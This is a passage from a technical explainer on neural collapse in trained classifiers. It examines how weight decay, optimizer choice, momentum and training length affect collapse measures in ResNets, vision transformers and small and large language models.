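AdamW at ordinary settings gives similar results to training with no weight decay. A ResNet9 trained on FashionMNIST with SGD and no decay reached perfect training accuracy within 40 epochs, but in runs of up to 2,000 epochs its lowest NC1, NC2 and NC3 were about 0.2, 0.55 and 0.7, close to AdamW's 0.20, 0.54 and 0.78. With decay, SGD reached about 0.02, 0.2 and 0.13 in 200 epochs. This agrees with the sign gradient descent example, where decoupled decay of 0.0005 has almost no effect, and with AdamW's much lower NC1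 at a decay of 5.

In another test, the researchers moved gradually from AdamW to Adam by shifting weight decay from the decoupled to the coupled form, keeping the total at 0.0005. On MNIST, NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly as the coupled share grew, while validation accuracy hardly changed. Networks with quite different last-layer geometry can therefore be about equally accurate on new images.

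Zhao, Cheng and colleagues conclude that neural collapse requires weight decay within practical training times, though they cannot rule out that it would eventually occur without it. The conclusion holds less strictly for within-class variance, because the NC1 ratio fell to about 0.2 without weight decay. These measurements also exclude directions that don't affect the classifier's output, where the norm penalty matters most in theory.

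### Momentum and the number of epochs

Momentum strengthened the effect of weight decay on collapse. Two SGD runs with a weight decay of 0.005, one with momentum 0.7 and one with 0.9, reached almost the same final training loss, but the run with higher momentum ended much closer to collapse. The researchers take this as evidence that momentum does more than speed up training. However, raising momentum from 0.7 to 0.9 also roughly triples the effective learning rate and the total amount of decay. A run with momentum 0.7 and three times the learning rate would separate these explanations. Without weight decay, lower momentum gave lower values of NC1 to NC3, which means more collapse.

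The comparison does show that two networks can have the same loss and different degrees of collapse. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) similarly separates loss from collapse in theory, analysing how within-class variance shrinks under gradient descent independently of whether the training loss has converged. Training accuracy and loss are therefore poor substitutes for measuring collapse directly.

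Extending training tenfold, to 2,000 epochs, improved NC1 and NC2 somewhat for AdamW at some strengths of weight decay but hardly changed NC0 and NC3. With SGD, it lowered all the measures a little further, and more weight decay still meant more collapse.

Curves may flatten late in training only because the learning rate schedule has made the steps tiny. The schedule divided the learning rate by ten after each third of a run. Under SGD with decoupled weight decay, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, so about 90% of the total decay falls in the first third and less than 1% in the last. The number of epochs alone is therefore a weak description of how long a network has trained, including in claims that subclasses survived 1,000 epochs.

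None of these runs tested subclasses, because every network learned the original labels of its dataset and the researchers fitted no probes for finer categories. The closest evidence is the nine merged-label runs of Yang and colleagues, where the groups were clearer at some combinations of learning rate and weight decay than at others. Repeating their experiment with AdamW, once at a weight decay of 0.0005 and once at 5, would show whether the original classes become harder to recover as the NC1 ratio falls.

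### Larger networks and vision transformers

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Adam and AdamW for 90 epochs, and again found no full collapse under AdamW. Their results for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 were less clear. As weight decay increased, NC0 rose and then fell under both optimizers, and NC3 was lowest at intermediate weight decay. They kept every run with at least 50% training accuracy, so many of these networks may have been far from the terminal phase.

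Another vision transformer came much closer to variability collapse under AdamW. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) trained a six-layer network on MNIST, first with cross-entropy and then with squared error. Over three runs, the network's NC1 ratio dropped below 0.05 after 400 to 420 epochs and levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021 within 800 epochs. It never fell below 0.01, the stricter of the study's two thresholds for collapse. MNIST is the easiest of the common datasets, so this result does not show what happens on harder ones.

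In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe their fully connected networks, ResNet-18s and vision transformers as far from collapse, with NC1 ratios above 1. For each test image, they recorded only whether each last-layer neuron was positive or negative, then assigned the most common label among the training images with the most similar sign patterns. In large enough networks, this was about as accurate as the full classifier on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Images of the same class therefore had similar sign patterns even though much of the variance within classes remained. The experiment does not show whether that variance separates subclasses.

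### Next tokens as classes

A language model is also a classifier. It predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the preceding text, called the context. A linear last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, so each token acts as a label.

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) measured neural collapse in 230 small transformers with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They trained the models on TinyStories, about 2.1 million children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They varied the width (the number of features) from 64 to 1,024, the depth from 1 to 12 layers and the training length from 1 to 10 epochs.

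Language does not meet the usual conditions for neural collapse. TinyStories contains 29,233 different tokens, each of which is a class, but even a 1,024-dimensional space can hold only 1,025 equally spaced class means. The classes also vary widely in size, with an average of 16,000 examples per token and a standard deviation of over 32,000.

The labels are also ambiguous. More than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only about three quarters of these continue with a comma. Identical contexts have identical features, so examples with different next tokens lie at exactly the same point. However long training runs, the average loss on this prediction cannot fall below about 0.56. These models therefore have no terminal phase in the sense of Papyan and colleagues.

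Wu and Papyan measured variability with a modified version of the ratio that Galanti and colleagues used. For two tokens $c$ and $c'$, it is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^4},$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the total variance of the features that precede token $c$. The original version has the squared distance in the denominator. The fourth power gives more weight to pairs of tokens that are hard to tell apart. Averaged over all pairs, this measure fell sharply as models became wider, and less as they became deeper. It fell further with more epochs and with a weight decay of 0.1 instead of 0.0005. Models with lower values also predicted new text better.

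The fourth power makes these trends hard to interpret. If all features become ten times larger, the variance grows a hundredfold and the denominator ten thousandfold, so the measure falls to a hundredth of its value even though the arrangement is the same. Wu and Papyan found that class means moved away from the global mean as width and training increased, so part of the reported collapse may be a change of scale. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that what appears to be the same variant of the measure produced a spurious trend of two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of the paper.

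Comparing models of equal size largely avoids this problem. Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one model, varying only the order of the training data. Copies with less variability still tended to have lower loss on new text, but variability accounted for only 19% of the differences in loss, and the result was barely significant ($p=0.0485$).

### Contexts with the same next token

Two contexts usually have different correct outputs, even if the same token happens to follow both. This generally makes the contexts before a token unlike subclasses such as poodles and beagles, which share the correct output "dog".

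Suppose "ball" follows one context 90% of the time and "stone" 10%, while "ball" and "doll" each follow another context half of the time. When both contexts precede "ball" in the training text, they are examples of the same class. If a model gave them the same features, its best prediction for both would be 70% "ball", 25% "doll" and 5% "stone", with an average loss of 0.746. With separate features, the average loss could be as low as 0.509. Merging these contexts therefore raises the loss, unlike merging poodles and beagles. The model needs most of the variation among contexts that precede the same token to make its predictions, so the survival of that variation is not evidence that networks keep distinctions they were never taught.

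The argument is weaker for long contexts. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, whose small transformers lost their early structure, point out that a long context rarely occurs twice in training, so nearly every one has a single next token in the data. A model that could memorise all of them could in principle collapse, because it would face no ambiguity. But language models usually train for only a few epochs, which leaves them far from that point. In Zhao and colleagues' artificial languages, the label pattern was generally strongest near the output, and similarities in meaning could remain visible in earlier layers.

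Words with several meanings come closer to ordinary subclasses. Some contexts before "bat" are about animals and others are about sport, but the label is the same. In one of Wu and Papyan's largest models, trained for ten epochs, 13 of 15 such words had a mean closer to the global mean than the average token did. Separate meanings could produce this, because the average of two vectors of length 1 at right angles has a length of 0.71. A single broad cloud of contexts could also produce it. Wu and Papyan suggest that a token's clusters may reflect its meanings, but they did not test whether the features separate those meanings. The meanings would still not be hidden subclasses in the strict sense, because each one also changes which other tokens are likely.

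### Variance in larger language models

Abrahao measured 14 published models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The tokens are sorted into categories by running k-means on their mean features, usually with ten clusters. The total variance is then split exactly into three parts: variation among the contexts of one token, differences between tokens in the same category, and differences between categories. Each part is a share of the total, so the scale of the features does not affect it.

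In 13 of the 14 models, variation among the contexts of one token made up 79% to 91% of the variance near the output. Variance within a token's class was therefore about 4 to 11 times the variance between tokens, the opposite of variability collapse. The within-token share was 69% in GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on one line. The share did not fall consistently with model size. It was 82.5% in the smallest Pythia model and 88.5% in the largest. Increasing the number of tokens from about 500 to more than 24,000 made little difference.

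Abrahao proves, for categories of two tokens, that features cannot collapse to one point per category if the choice between the tokens depends on the context. The required spread grows with how much information the context gives about that choice. But the tokens are the training labels and the categories are groups of labels, so the theorem does not rule out collapse to one point per token or explain the large variation among contexts of the same token. In Abrahao's measurements, the differences between tokens in a category were larger where context mattered more for the choice, but the total variance showed no such pattern.

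In artificial languages, structure rose and then fell during training, but in language models it can partly return, at least when it concerns similarities between different labels. In saved versions of the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5% to 7% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes, it then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. A second family, OLMo-2, met three of the four criteria that Abrahao had set in advance, and its low point came after the same number of training tokens as Pythia's.
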